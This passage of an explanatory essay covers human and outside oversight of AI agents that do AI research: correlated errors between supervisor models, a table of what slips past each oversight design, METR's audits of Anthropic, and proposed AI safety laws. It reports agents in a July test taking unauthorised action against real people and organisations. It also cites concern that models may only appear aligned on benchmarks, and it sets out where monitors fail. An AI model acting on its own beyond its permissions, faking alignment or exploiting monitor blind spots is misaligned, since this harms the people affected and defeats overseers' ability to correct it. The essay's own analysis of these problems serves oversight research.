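It is also a Qwen3 model supervising other Qwen models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing a supervisor from another company seems an obvious solution, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and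 their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept one is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose a model and its supervisor each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving the supervisor's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 6.3%.

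Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the judgements, that share rose slightly. When choosing a supervisor, its accuracy therefore probably matters more than who made it. The models judged fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

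An overseer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can ask both models, separately, whether an owner allowed a change and whether the owner did not allow it. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models give consistent but wrong answers.

### What gets past each design

| Design | What must be trusted | How often it acts | What can get through |
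|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | The written rules | Before each update | Harm that no rule describes |
| Human filter | The reviewers | Periodically, on a sample | Unread data and the reviewers' own mistakes |
| Return to a checkpoint | The saved version and the measure of drift | At intervals or after an alarm | Harm below the limit, flaws in the saved version, and copies in other agents |
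| Higher temperature | The agents' existing range of behaviour | Whenever agents generate data | Unsafe outputs, which may become more common |
| Outside data | The people who choose the data | Periodically, in small amounts | Problems that the data do not cover |
| Forgetting or pruning | The rule for choosing what to delete | Periodically | Harm that the rule misses, and the loss of useful constraints |
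| ANCHOR | The supervising model | At every step, or on a sample | Errors that it shares with the agents, and advice that they ignore |

Combining several designs helps only if they do not all rely on the same judgement. Wang and colleagues would prune memories with the same safety measures that their filter uses, so a harmful example that passes the filter would probably survive the pruning too. It would be better to pair the filter with a person who regularly judges a few new cases without seeing the filter's results. Consistent disagreement in one direction would show that the filter is biased, and the person could correct it before the bias spread through the whole population.

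## Outside audits of AI-run research and proposed laws

Companies that build the most capable AI models already have to decide how much human judgement to keep in their research, because agents now do much of the work on the next models. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports the figure from a letter to the prime minister by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body for advanced AI. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the company changed the rating models between February and August, that change could account for part of the rise.

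OpenAI instead measures agent work in hours. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who did nothing but review would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work, compared with two hours in January. The agents complete nearly half of these multi-hour research tasks without human help.

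No leading laboratory has fully automated AI development. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* defines recursive self-improvement as AI development that needs no human intervention, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The agents also get feedback from their experiments, and the companies test models before using them more widely. But if the agents' output keeps growing faster than the number of reviewers, each human judgement will have to cover more work.

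### Oversight inside the company

A company's AI agents don't control its internal reviewers, but the company does. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI commits to reviewing a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

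The reviews provide fresh human judgement. A safety case mostly organises evidence for somebody to judge. A halt order gives the agents no information about what people want, but it stops a bad change from spreading while people investigate, if somebody notices the problem.

Such oversight can correct for failures that a fixed set of tests would miss, as an episode from July shows. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

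OpenAI has also accepted delays. In an August statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. But the managers who order a pause can also end it, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the public has no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time, and that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last. OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems had also recently left.

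### What outside evaluators have examined

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included the raw text in which the models reason before they answer.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's evidence included an internal survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

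METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

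They could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

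Readers cannot check most of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that it omits a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions mattered.

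Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR has close ties to the industry and published its report shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. News of rapid progress could please investors. But METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and its May review was unfavourable, so there is little sign of bias in its findings. METR's dependence on voluntary access is a more serious limit, because a company can refuse it.

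METR also resembles the observer in Schaul's closed system, who watches the agent but cannot correct it. METR's judgement changes how Anthropic trains its models only if Anthropic acts on it.

### Bills and an international compact

Governments could give outside judgement more force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. In Congress, a June draft described in *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to third-party audits.

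The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, goes further. Its sponsors announced it in November in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external use. The internal tests matter for self-improvement because a model can help build its successor without ever being released to the public. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

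The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on growth would be hard to enforce. If the limit were 1.5 times the historical rate, Anthropic could argue that it had complied, because METR's benchmark estimate for the company is 1.9 but other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The draft also allows limits on inputs to development, such as computing power, which would be easier to measure.

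Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that Casar also wants the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Neither ban is law. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the problem of distinguishing recursive self-improvement from routine AI development. If the ban covered only research with no human involvement, a company might comply by having one employee approve everything without reading it. A useful law would have to specify what the employee must examine and be able to stop.

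In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham proposes an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies next year. Under its four guardrails, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI would serve the public good. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting. For now, Britain is asking companies to be open and offering them independent evaluation.

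These arrangements provide different kinds of outside signal:

| Arrangement | Outside the company? | Signal it provides | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviews and halt orders | No | Fresh human judgement and company tests | Yes, if managers choose to |
| METR's assessments | Yes, but dependent on access | Fresh human judgement of the company's evidence | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes | Fresh human judgement and government tests | Yes |
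| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Yes | None of its own, though it could preserve human judgement inside the company | Yes |
| Manchester Compact | Yes | Fresh human judgement from independent experts | Not yet settled |

Most of the checks happen just before a model enters wider use, and none of the proposals would require a sealed audit of every update. Between official checks, the agents would still depend on whatever signals the company provides.

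### Objections to outside oversight

Stricter oversight costs money and slows research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that tighter security in OpenAI's research environments took substantial engineering work and caused significant delays. A company that accepts such delays alone may fall behind its rivals, which is a good argument for rules that bind every company. The Decoder reports that Anthropic supports having the option of a pause that others can verify.

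Laws can also be too slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, while Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. The draft would partly address this by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

Secrecy is harder to resolve, because each additional evaluator with access to confidential information could leak it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Evaluators who work on a company's premises, as the SAFE AI Act envisages, may need to take less information off-site.

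Cotra (2026), by contrast, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. Companies could meet much of this demand for transparency by publishing their results and reasoning while keeping the test cases hidden from the agents. This would not work when the results themselves reveal how to speed up AI research, which was Anthropic's concern.

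Auditors may also understand too little. METR's eleven weeks amount to roughly 1,100 hours of work. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and together they work that many hours in a little over two minutes. More staff would not fully solve the problem. In its letter to the prime minister, quoted by Faisal, the AI Security Institute warned that nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers want. Cotra adds that models may only have learned to do well on alignment benchmarks, in which case choosing models by those scores would favour the appearance of compliance.

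But an auditor does not have to follow everything the agents do to spot a weak argument. METR could see that Anthropic's survey was poor evidence without being better than Claude at research. Outside audits are therefore more useful for exposing unsupported claims of safety than for proving that a system is safe.

Testing can also do harm. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. An outside evaluator needs containment as good as the company's own.

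Finally, companies may capture the people who oversee them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let laboratories pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block only models that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A gradual loss of alignment might not meet that standard until very late.

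Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill. The payment rule would also let a company replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one the following year. A regulator could prevent this by collecting the fees and assigning the evaluators itself.
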